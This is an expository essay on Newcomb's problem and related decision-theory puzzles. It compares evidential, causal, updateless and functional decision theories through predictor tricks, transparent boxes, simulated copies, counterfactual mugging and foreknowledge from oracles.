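A predictor can have a good record without any skill at telling one-boxers from two-boxers. Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes. A predictor that always leaves the opaque box empty will be right 99% of the time, yet everyone who takes one box will get nothing. The statistician Radford Neal discusses a version of this worry, due to Isaac Levi, in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), and therefore requires the predictor to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. A run of 10 or 17 correct predictions should change the agent's mind only if it includes both one-boxers and two-boxers.

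An agent may know something that makes the predictor's record irrelevant to its own case. Neal quotes a story, meant to make two-boxing look foolish, in which an oracle called Cassandra has been right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that she could have worked out that it was empty. Her classmates had just scoffed at someone for taking one box, so she knew that philosophy students take both and that Cassandra would have predicted she would too. Given that knowledge, taking one box would not have been evidence that the opaque box held a million, and EDT would also have told her to take both.

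In a second case of Neal's, people choose at random. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart predicts correctly for 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take two. But an agent that has settled on a 0.8 probability of taking one box can infer that the predictor put it in the first group and filled the box, so it should take both boxes, even under EDT.

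Such exceptions are more plausible when the predictor is only moderately accurate. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent with an unusual background may think they are among the 10% it misjudges. Neal notes that this is much harder to believe when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time. The predictors in his own examples are modestly accurate and use only statistical differences between groups of people. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the person's thoughts, which raises the separate possibility that the agent is the simulation.

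The timing of the prediction matters too. In 2013 the philosopher Peter Slezak suggested a predictor that detects a decision from brain signals 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal dismisses this because it leaves less than half a second to think after the box is filled. Any deliberation before the box is filled can affect its contents without deception or backward causation, and CDT would have to count that effect.

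### Choosing by coin

An experiment can distinguish prediction from a trick, which more correct predictions of the usual sort cannot do. After the box has been filled and closed, the agent tosses a coin to decide how many boxes to take. A psychologist who cannot foresee the toss will be right half the time, while a trapdoor that responds to the choice will make the box's contents match it every time.

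Suppose an agent initially thinks prediction is 10,000 times as probable as a trick. Each time the box matches a choice made by coin flip, the odds in favour of the trick double. After four matches, the trick has a probability of about 0.0016 and CDT recommends taking one box. After 14, the trick is more probable than prediction. A single mismatch would rule out an infallible trick.

The first complication Neal considers is that the predictor might foresee the random choice. A person could "randomise" by checking whether the digits of their phone number add up to an even number, but a predictor with a good enough simulation could do the same sum, or even simulate a coin flip. The experimenters would need something harder to foresee, such as radioactive decay. The second complication is Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the person will choose at random.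 Neal thinks this rule makes about as much sense as penalising people who use logarithms. If someone under this rule took one box because of a coin flip and found a million in it, that would be strong evidence against an infallible predictor that filled the box in advance.

A bystander could also look into the back of the box before the choice and say nothing until afterwards. This would catch somebody switching the contents, but it would not detect an influence on the past, because the million would have been there all along.

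| | Matches when people deliberate | Matches when people follow a coin | Contents change after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 50% | 50% | No |
| Prediction that cannot foresee the coin | 100% | 50% | No |
| Someone switches the contents | 100% | 100% | Sometimes |
| The choice affects the past | 100% | 100% | No |

Only the coin matters for the agent's choice, since CDT recommends one box under both of the last two hypotheses. If the prediction hypothesis is right, the winnings of people who let a coin choose will also illustrate the causal theorist's argument. The box is equally likely to be full whichever option the coin chose, so those who took two boxes will be $1,000 richer on average than those who took one. Among people who deliberate, by contrast, the one-boxers will be $999,000 richer.

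Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argue for two-boxing along similar lines. They treat a choice as an intervention, which the agent sets from outside the causes that would otherwise have produced it. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, an article published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, explains that standard causal models then make the choice uncorrelated with anything it does not cause, including the prediction. The article calls the approach promising but disputes their argument for it. Deciding by coin flip separates the choice from its usual causes. Much of the disagreement between EDT and CDT is over whether an agent that deliberates should think of its choice in the same way.

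### Explaining away the appeal of one box

If suspicion of a trick can make CDT recommend one box, it may also explain why so many people find one box attractive. *Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem*, an unpublished 2006 manuscript by the philosopher Dilip Ninan, proposes this kind of explanation. On this explanation, people say they accept that their choice cannot affect the box, but the predictor's record is so impressive that they imagine a situation in which their choice does affect it. Under CDT, somebody with a 1% suspicion of influence should take one box, because one-boxing is then worth $9,000 more. Their intuition would be the right answer to a slightly different problem and would not support EDT.

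The payoffs support this explanation, because a causal theorist needs a suspicion of only one in 1,000 to take one box. Doubt about whether the predictor has any skill could explain the appeal of two boxes in the same way only if the doubt were nearly total. An evidential theorist who is 99% sure that the predictor is just lucky should still take one box.

Changing the payoffs would also test this explanation. If the transparent box holds $100,000 and the predictor is 99% accurate, taking one box is worth $990,000 under EDT and taking both is worth $110,000. But a 1% suspicion of a trick is no longer enough to make taking one box the better choice under CDT. If most people still wanted only one box, they would have to suspect a trick much more strongly or have some other reason.

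A less accurate predictor also tests Ninan's explanation. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. That would fit the explanation, because people can account for such a record without supposing that their choice influences what is in the box. EDT would still favour one box, with an expected $600,000 against $401,000 for two. Neal disagrees with Nozick and thinks that many people would take one box even then. If Neal is right, suspicion of influence is at most part of the reason people take one box.

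### Newcomb University

Elga's (2019) short play *Newcomb University* offers both sides an embarrassing example. Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, works in a building full of special electrical outlets and keeps sticking his finger in them. Each outlet scans his brain as he approaches and chooses one of two programs.

| | Outlet predicted that he would touch it | Outlet predicted that he would not |
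|---|---|---|
| He touches it | Shock | Pleasant melody |
| He does not | Slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Touching is better in each column, so Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time. Nobody has ever heard the melody. Most first-year students avoid the shocks by leaving the outlets alone, and a cat that touches one avoids doing it again.

His colleague Professor Evidentia wants to minimise the number of shocks that other people suffer. She meets a visitor, Ms. Neutra, and prepares to use a stun gun on her. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would do this. If it predicted that she would not, it gave Neutra 20 shocks then. For Evidentia, using the gun is good news, because it means Neutra will almost certainly suffer one shock in total instead of 20. Neutra remembers what happened and offers to tell her, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears.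 Either answer would make the shock pointless, so Evidentia would not give it, and the device would have predicted that.

Neutra thinks both professors are irrational, and most readers will probably agree. But the two choices have the same structure, apart from details that should not matter, so anyone who rejects Causey's choice seems committed to accepting Evidentia's. Elga conjectures that our intuitions are wrong in at least one of the cases, rather than concluding that we need a theory that condemns both. He suggests that we may not fully believe the professors' descriptions, because the outlets look ordinary and the device on the ceiling looks like a smoke detector. He cites Ninan among those who have raised such doubts, and he thinks that defenders of either theory should explain the intuitions against it.

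Such doubts help Causey's side more than Evidentia's. Suppose the worse shock is 10% worse than the regular one, and hearing the melody is worth as much as avoiding a tenth of a shock. Touching an outlet then leaves Causey better off by a tenth of a shock if it is special, and worse off by a whole shock if it is ordinary. CDT therefore tells him not to touch an outlet if he is more than about 9% confident that it is ordinary. EDT would tell Evidentia to refrain only if she were more than 95% confident that she was looking at a smoke detector, because the expected number of shocks from refraining is 20 times the probability that the device works. A mildly suspicious reader therefore has a reason to reject Causey's behaviour that a causal theorist can accept, but EDT still recommends Evidentia's behaviour under the same suspicion.

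An evidential theorist has a better reply, which Elga also mentions. Readers tend to see the scene from the point of view of Neutra, who knows whether she got the 20 shocks. Everyone agrees that Evidentia should put the gun down if she knows this too, but readers easily forget that she doesn't. Her refusal to listen makes the reply less comfortable, though.

### Price and Liu's dilemma

Ninan considers it a mistake to feel that the choice influences the box. In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) ask what entitles the causal theorist to call this a mistake. They start from a 1954 example by the philosopher Michael Dummett. Dummett imagines that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it contains no bill, and that after months of this he can find no ordinary explanation. He thinks it would be rational to go on saying it, because the good evidence is "not merely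 collected but brought about".

Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!". The envelope's contents are already fixed, so Dummett would save tuppence by keeping quiet whether or not it contains a bill. This makes it a Newcomb problem, in which paying to say the word corresponds to taking one box. In 1954 Dummett called the connection "quasi-causal". Ten years later he was willing to call it backwards causation, and if it is, CDT also recommends paying. He would have said "Click!" in both years, so only his use of the word "cause" seems to have changed.

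According to Price and Liu, the causal theorist now has two options, and both are bad.

1. She can define causation without mentioning rational action, for example by requiring causes to come no later than their effects. She must then explain why a rational agent should care about causation so defined, when ignoring it reliably leaves people richer.
2. She can define a cause as something it would be rational to do in order to get the effect. But then she has to know whether it is rational to take one box before she can say whether doing so causes the million to be there. CDT can't settle the dispute.

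They do not think every correlation calls for this treatment. In a standard example, a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. People who quit smoking to avoid cancer have the gene as often as people who continue, so they lose the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing. Both sides can agree that quitting is an ineffective strategy without first settling what causes what. In Newcomb's problem, however, both sides agree that people who take one box to get the million do get it.

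A causal theorist might answer that if the one-boxer had taken both boxes, they would have had $1,000 more. Price and Liu reply that this is disputed for the same reason, since the causal theorist's opponent can say that the predictor would then have left the opaque box empty. In *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?*, Pruss (2010) draws a related distinction between cases where the prediction might have been different if the agent had chosen differently and cases where it would have been the same. He suspects that causal theorists should not accept that losing out in Newcomb cases counts significantly against their theory.

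Price and Liu also compare two-boxers to someone who sees in a reliable crystal ball that a fair coin will land tails, but still accepts an even bet on heads because the coin is fair. David Lewis thought that beliefs about chance should usually guide credence, but not when we have evidence like this. Ned Hall held that the crystal ball shows that the chance itself is unusual. Lewis and Hall disagree about the word "chance", but both would refuse the bet. Price and Liu think we can similarly say either that CDT has exceptions or that causation is unusual in Newcomb's problem, and take one box either way.

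The comparison is unfair to two-boxers. The person who bets on heads ignores evidence about the coin, but two-boxers accept the evidence about the box. After taking both boxes, they are willing to bet that the opaque one is empty. They just deny that this evidence gave them a reason to choose differently.

The coin experiment also gives the causal theorist a better answer to the first half of the dilemma than an appeal to the order of events. She can say that one thing influences another if they remain correlated when a random device decides whether the first occurs. Researchers use this test to find out which medicines work, so its connection with successful action is easy to see. If saying "Click!" were still correlated with the absence of a bill when a coin decided whether Dummett said it, a causal theorist should pay the tuppence. If the correlation disappeared, she could say that whatever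 had prompted him to speak before had also been related to the absence of a bill.

This does not refute Price and Liu. A defender of their view can reply that the agent will choose by deliberating, and that people who deliberate and take one box get the million. But it does give causal theorists a reason, independent of Newcomb's problem, to care about influence. It also leaves a substantial difference between prediction and a trick, because the two hypotheses imply different things about who will get rich when people follow the coin.

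### Whether the agent could be certain

The usual reply to suggestions of a trick is that the problem rules tricks out. Nozick explicitly set aside influence backwards in time. Neal's version requires people to know how the set-up works and to have such good evidence that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken. If the agent's credence in a trick is stipulated to be 0, an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes whatever the predictor's record, and a case with a trapdoor is a different problem.

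This is a legitimate way to pose a problem if the aim is to find out what CDT implies, since we can then give the agent any credences we like. Price and Liu object that a causal theorist who stipulates normal causation still has to explain why it should guide action in such an abnormal case. Another objection is that people's intuitions about the problem may not reflect the stipulation, and Ninan's explanation relies on this mismatch.

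The stipulation also makes it less clear what the problem implies for agents who have to get their beliefs from evidence. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, points out that an agent can face Newcomb's problem without a real predictor if it believes that somebody has predicted its choice. The standard verdict on CDT also requires the agent to believe that its choice does not affect what is in the box.

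With the usual payoffs, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes if the agent's credence in influence is below one in 1,000, and evidence could justify a credence that low. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that a trick and genuine prediction are equally probable. It then learns that three inspections of the box found no trick, though each had a 95% chance of exposing one. If the inspections were independent, the odds are now 8,000 to 1 against a trick. But they might not be independent, since a competent trickster would prepare for all three.

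Choices made by tossing a coin provide more convincing evidence. A trapdoor that jams one time in a hundred would produce a mismatch on only 1% of these choices, whereas a predictor that could not foresee the coin would produce one on half of them. Two mismatches would therefore take the agent from even odds to 2,500 to 1 against the trick. If the predictor were still nearly always right about people who deliberated, EDT would recommend one box and CDT would recommend both, without any stipulation. Neal's predictors, with their modest accuracy and familiar methods, would also give the agent little reason to suspect a trick.

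None of this evidence would bring the agent's credence in a trick to exactly 0, and the remaining credence matters if the prizes are more unequal. With $1 in the transparent box and $1,000,000 at stake in the other, CDT recommends taking one box if the probability of a trick is above one in a million, and two mismatches would not lower the agent's credence below that. CDT recommends two boxes for every pair of prizes only if the agent's credence in a trick is exactly 0.

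If that certainty turned out to be wrong, the agent could not correct it by conditioning. Suppose there is a trapdoor, and the box's contents match 100 choices in a row that people made by tossing coins. The agent would attribute this to luck, take both boxes and leave with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it then saw the trapdoor open, and had also ruled out faked or mistaken observations, it would be conditioning on an event it had given probability 0.

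## Seeing what a perfect predictor should have prevented

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem never makes a mistake, and the agent is certain of this. Two of the four outcomes then have probability 0:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Probability 0 |
| Take both boxes | Probability 0 | $1,000 |

EDT compares the two remaining outcomes and takes one box. The usual argument for taking both boxes is that doing so dominates taking one, meaning it pays more in each column. But each column now contains an outcome the agent is sure will not happen. *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem*, a post on LessWrong, calls it an epistemic failure to consider those outcomes at all.

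A comment under the post answers with an argument adapted from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. A rational person never walks into traffic, so they could conclude that they cannot be hit by a car, and step into the road. To avoid this mistake, they have to consider what would happen if they stepped out, even though they are certain not to. The five-and-ten problem also shows that an agent has to consider actions it is certain not to take, so a probability of 0 is not enough to exclude an outcome from the argument.

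A better reason to exclude it would be that it could not have happened even if the agent had chosen differently. "The predictor never errs" doesn't settle this, because it may mean only that every prediction in fact comes true. If it also means that the prediction would have been right whatever the agent did, then an agent who took both boxes would have found the opaque one empty, as Price and Liu's one-boxer could say. In that case, the dominance argument fails. Standard CDT holds the contents fixed, so it still values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

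### A million in plain view

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* considers a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor works out what the agent would do if it saw $1,000,000 in the large box, and puts the money there only if the agent would then take the large box alone. Suppose that an agent resolved to take both boxes sees the million.

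If the predictor is perfect and follows this rule, the agent can't both see the million and take both boxes. An agent that was certain of the predictor, the rule and its own resolve has therefore received zero-probability evidence. If it was slightly less certain, it can consider four explanations:

- The predictor has made a mistake.
- The agent is a simulation that the predictor is running to find out what the real agent would do.
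- There is a trick, such as fake money in the large box.
- The agent will not do what it intends, and the predictor foresaw this.

The last explanation seems odd, but it is familiar from stories about time travel. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) discuss an example from the philosopher Nikk Effingham. A healthy and determined man plans to travel back to 1930 and kill his grandfather, and a bookmaker offers odds of ten million to one on a bet that he will succeed. Nobody should bet on him, however good his aim, because his success would mean that he was never born. David Lewis expected something ordinary, like a sudden noise or a loss of nerve, to stop such a traveller. Similarly, the agent looking at the million should consider that it might fumble or change its mind.

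Suppose there is no simulation. The agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a trick that shows everyone a box of fake money, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will take only the large box despite its resolve. After it sees the million, its credences depend on how often the predictor errs:

| Explanation | Predictor errs 1 time in 100 | Predictor errs 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor has made a mistake | 0.83 | 0.0005 |
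| The money is fake | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| The agent will take only the large box | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The better the predictor, the more the agent should doubt either the money or its own resolve.

If the agent has checked that the money is real, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT recommended one-boxing when the box was opaque because one-boxing was evidence that the million was there, but an agent that can see the million already knows this.

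But a small chance of fake money makes the theories disagree. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time, the chance of a trick is 1 in 1,000, and the agent has not yet decided what to do. An honest predictor seldom shows a full box to an agent that will take both, while the trickster always does. So, given that the agent sees the million, the money is fake with probability 0.09 if the agent takes both boxes and 0.001 if it takes only the large box. EDT values taking both at about $910,000 and taking only the large box at about $999,000, so it recommends taking only the large box. CDT uses the same credence in a trick for both acts, so it still values taking both at $1,000 more.

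With a perfect predictor and no other explanation, taking both has probability 0 once the agent has seen the million, so EDT can't assign it a value. If we treat perfection as the limit of ever rarer errors, the value is $1,001,000. If we keep a tiny fixed chance of fake money while the errors disappear, the value falls to $1,000. As with an unexpected price in a market, the answer depends on which unlikely explanation becomes negligible first, here a prediction error or fake money.

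### One simulated copy

Now suppose tricks and changes of mind are impossible, but the predictor runs one simulation of the agent. It always shows the simulated copy a full box. It then fills the real box if the copy took the large box alone and leaves it empty if the copy took both, except that it does the opposite by mistake 1% of the time. The copy can't tell that it is a copy, so before looking, the agent thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real.

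If the agent is resolved to take both boxes, the copy is certain to see the million, but the real agent sees it with probability 0.01. An agent who sees it is therefore the copy with odds of 100 to 1, a probability of 0.99. If the agent is resolved to take one box, the real agent sees the million with probability 0.99, so the probability of being the copy is only about 0.50.

The copy's choice affects how much money the real agent gets. Suppose the copy cares about this and the agent is resolved to take both boxes. CDT holds fixed that the real agent will take both. The real agent then gets $991,000 on average if the copy takes one box and $11,000 if the copy takes both. To get the values in the table, we weight these averages by 0.99 and the real agent's own payoffs, $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both, by 0.01. EDT also takes into account that the copy and the real agent will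 choose alike.

| | Take the large box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation, EDT and CDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One simulated copy, CDT | $991,000 | $20,800 |
| One simulated copy, EDT | $995,000 | $20,800 |

Both theories now recommend taking only the large box. CDT still does after the agent has changed its resolve, because the probability of being the copy is 0.50, far above the threshold of about one in 1,000. That threshold is close to the one for suspecting a trapdoor when the box was opaque.

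This argument works only if the copy cares about the real agent. A copy that wanted money for itself would get nothing from either act, so it would decide as if it were real and take both boxes. One commenter on *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* imagines a less selfish copy that is content to vanish a moment later because the real agent will be rich.

The copy must also be able to wonder whether it is the copy or the real agent. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* objects that a predictor may need to simulate only the part of a mind that makes decisions. An agent with a full mental life could then be sure that it was real, provided it could tell itself apart from such a simulation. A predictor that used statistics about similar people would not create a copy. So the simulation hypothesis can give an agent following EDT or CDT a reason to leave the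 $1,000, but only with certain predictors and preferences.

### Choosing before looking

An agent could instead choose a policy, a rule that fixes what it will do for each observation it might make. Suppose there is no simulated copy, and the predictor errs 1% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing the million. The four policies have these average payoffs:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Average payoff |
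|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take it alone | Take it alone | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take it alone | $10,010 |

Before the agent looks, EDT favours the policy in the top row. CDT favours it only if the agent chooses before the prediction, when the policy can still affect the prediction. Once the predictor has acted, CDT holds the box's contents fixed and recommends taking both boxes whether that box is full or empty.

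Even an agent that chose the best policy will want to abandon it when it sees the million, because both theories now recommend taking the extra $1,000. It can prevent this by binding itself in advance, for example by depositing $1,001 that it will lose if it sees the million and takes both boxes. Taking both would then leave it with $999,999, so it would take only the million.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) does not need the deposit. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai's original 2009 statement of the theory, describes an agent that knows its own program. When the agent receives an observation, it considers what would happen if its program returned each possible act for that observation. It then adds up the results over all the worlds it considered at the start, weighting them by their original probabilities instead of conditioning on the observation.

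After seeing the million, this agent still takes into account the worlds where the large box is empty. The predictor bases its decision on what the same program returns for a full box, so a program that returned "take both" would find the large box empty in 99% of cases. The agent therefore takes only the large box. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, also recommends this choice. Under this theory, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a mathematical function that both its reasoning and the predictor's model compute.

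An updateless agent can still learn in ordinary cases. Dai's post gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, all drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red and receives a score for accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, as an agent that conditioned on the earlier draws would.

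UDT never divides by the probability of an observation, so it never calculates 0/0. But if its prior rules out green balls, it still has no reason to prefer one response to a green ball over another. It does have a reason to prefer one plan in the transparent boxes problem, because the predictor responds to the plan. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that plans to take both boxes will never see the million, yet that plan costs it $999,000.

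The hardest cases for UDT are those where following the policy brings no benefit. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only for agents that would take it alone whether they found it full or empty. With an error rate of 1%, agents with this policy average $990,000, while those who always take both average $11,000. But one time in 100, an agent with the better policy finds the large box empty and must still leave the $1,000 beside it. Commenters under *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* disagree about a similar case with an infallible predictor. One would take the empty box whatever explanation the agent gave for it. Another replies that the predictor has already failed, so the agent should respond to the evidence and take the $1,000.

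The averages show why, before the prediction, someone would want to be the first kind of agent. But an agent facing an empty box clearly gains nothing by taking it. UDT has to maintain that we should judge the later act from the earlier point of view.

### Predictions about boxes that nobody sees

One might object that the predictor's rule is undefined. If an agent that takes both boxes never sees a full box, there may be no fact about what it would do on seeing one.

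We can answer this by defining the predictor's rule in terms of the agent's policy. Let f(full) and f(empty) be the acts the policy assigns to seeing the large box full and seeing it empty. A perfect predictor puts the million in the large box exactly when f(full) is "take the large box alone". This rule always has a definite result because a policy assigns an act to each observation, including one the agent will never make.

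A reader of *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* wrote a short program to show that taking both boxes is then a consistent outcome. The predictor runs the agent's program on the input "full", and the program returns "take both". The predictor therefore leaves the large box empty, and the real agent sees that it is empty and takes both. No one has to build a real situation in which the agent sees the large box full and takes both.

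According to the reply under the post, the program is consistent but is an interpretation of the problem. Taken literally, the original description puts the agent in front of a full box, and the only act compatible with a perfect predictor is to take only that box. The agent has a decision to make only if we allow that it might be seeing the million just in a simulation. According to the post, this is a matter of social convention, not mathematics. That seems right, but the convention is a good one because it gives every policy a definite payoff.

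Some rules for a predictor fail this test. Suppose the predictor must fill the large box exactly when the agent will in fact take it alone. If an agent takes both boxes when it sees the large one full, and only the large one when it sees it empty, either prediction will be false. An agent that does the reverse makes either prediction true, so the rule doesn't determine what is in the box. Under the rule over policies, the predictor leaves the large box empty for the first agent, which takes only that box and gets nothing, and fills it for the second.

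### Revising the prior without updating

UDT relies on the prior throughout the agent's life, so a mistake in the prior can do lasting damage. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong reference page, says that UDT does well in well-defined problems with a high prior probability, but that in some senses it does not learn.

One test case is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after heads. Under the prior, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Under UDT, the agent therefore pays even after seeing heads.

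Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) adds that the predictor returns every week with the same request, based on the same toss. The prior still gives heads a probability of 1/2, so an updateless agent pays each time. After two years it has paid $10,400 because of a coin it saw land heads at the start. One can reply that this is just a larger bet paid in instalments, and that the agent would have received over $1 million if the coin had landed tails.

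Demski also worries about strange hypotheses in a broad prior, such as worlds where powerful lizards reward agents for what they do in other worlds. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of one in a million to a world where lizards would pay it $1 trillion if its policy in our world was to refuse all medicine. An ordinary Bayesian can ignore the lizards once it learns that it isn't in their world. An updateless agent still counts an expected $1 million in favour of refusing medicine. Other lizards might reward the opposite policy, but the rewards wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

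The open-minded version, first proposed in 2023, lets the agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence. In particular, the agent can add a hypothesis it had not thought of. It then follows the policy that would have been best from the start under the enlarged prior.

Suppose an agent has never considered predictors and plans to take any money it sees. It finds $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, and then learns how the predictor decided what to put there. It adds this hypothesis to its prior, works out the payoffs of the four policies, and leaves the $1,000. Piermont's patient also extended his credences when he learned of a new possibility, but he then conditioned on his evidence. If the agent conditioned on seeing the million, it would take both boxes.

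The same method helps with the green ball. If the agent adds only the bag of nine white balls and one green ball to its prior, it has a reason to pay up to 90 cents for the ticket on white, no matter how small a positive probability it gives that bag. If it adds several bags with green balls, its choice of probabilities for them is as arbitrary as its choice of a second prior would be.

It is also unclear which changes the agent may make. If it could revise the probability of heads whenever it saw how a coin had landed, it would be an ordinary Bayesian and would refuse to pay the $100. Thinking of a new possibility is supposed to be different from learning which possibility is true, but a surprising observation often leads to both, as when seeing a green ball makes an agent think of bags with green balls.

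Adding hypotheses can cause problems for agents that do condition on their evidence, too. Under suitable conditions, a Bayesian whose prior gives some probability to the true hypothesis will eventually make nearly the same predictions as that hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn's proposal for "open-minded" Bayesian learning does not preserve this guarantee, and they offer a "forward-looking" alternative that preserves a version of it. Adding the true hypothesis therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that an agent will eventually predict well.

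### News from the future

The predictors discussed so far rely on facts from before the choice. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* considers agents whose information comes from the future. An agent has foreknowledge if it knows something about the future and the future event itself caused that belief. Gallow calls the source of the information, such as a time traveller or a crystal ball, the oracle.

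Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on a fair coin that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. The oracle says that the coin will land tails. A version of CDT that relies on the coin's objective chances values the bet at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so it recommends a bet the agent knows will lose. Gallow attributes this mistake to how this version supposes that the agent bets. Since the bet doesn't affect the toss, the agent should hold tails fixed when it considers betting, which makes the bet worth −$50.

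This solution does not work when the act can affect what the oracle foretold. A pauper about to go into battle has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour and a 10% chance if he does not. The oracle says that he will survive, but not whether he will have armour. Under EDT, he should keep his savings, because he gives survival a probability of 1 whether or not he buys armour. Lewis discussed a similar case in a letter of 1982, which Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote. He wrote "I have no idea" about whether it would be rational to buy the armour.

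Under CDT, the pauper's choice depends on what he expects to do. Gallow values his life at 10 and his savings at 1. If c is the pauper's credence that he will buy the armour, then

U(buy) = 9 + c

U(don't buy) = 11 − 9c

CDT recommends buying if c is above 1/5 and not buying if c is below 1/5. If the pauper is going to buy the armour, the oracle foresaw a battle in which he wore it, and without it he would have had a 90% chance of dying. The calculation therefore gives weight to his death even though he is certain that he will survive. This seems legitimate, because the oracle said that he would survive, not that he would survive whatever he did. The resulting dependence on c is harder to accept, and Gallow considers it a fault in CDT. But this kind of dependence also occurs without foreknowledge, as with Fusco's agent who can stay in Hoboken or take the bus.

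The oracle can also predict the agent's choice. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle says that it will take the $1. If the agent is certain that it will, it gives taking the $100 probability 0. Gallow thinks it should take the $100 anyway. As the agent reaches for the $100, it should become less confident that the oracle was right or that it remembers the prediction correctly. The agent could have known that it would take the $1 only if it was in fact going to make that bad choice.

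Stern proposes that an agent should instead hold its foreknowledge fixed when it evaluates an act. But suppose the oracle says the agent will take the $100. To evaluate taking the $1, the agent would have to suppose that it takes only the $1 and also only the $100. This is a contradiction, so there is no possibility in which to evaluate the act. Gallow's approach avoids this by letting the agent give up the prophecy.

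Bourne and Caddick Bourne doubt that cases like these can show which decision theory is correct. They argue that each side's choice can look absurd by the other side's standards without being irrational. In one of their examples, a version of Newcomb's problem, a machine receives a record from the future of how many boxes the agent took. An agent that tries to take both boxes can then get the million only through an accident, such as one hand failing at the last moment. They maintain that a causal theorist could still try to take both, because this at least gives the agent a chance at $1,001,000, though they accept that CDT does not require the attempt.

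This defence of two-boxing is weak because the choice here does influence what is in the box. If accidents stop the agent 1% of the time, trying to take both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, while taking one is worth $1,000,000. CDT should therefore recommend taking one box. The agent cannot get $1,001,000, since the machine leaves the opaque box empty whenever the agent succeeds in taking both.
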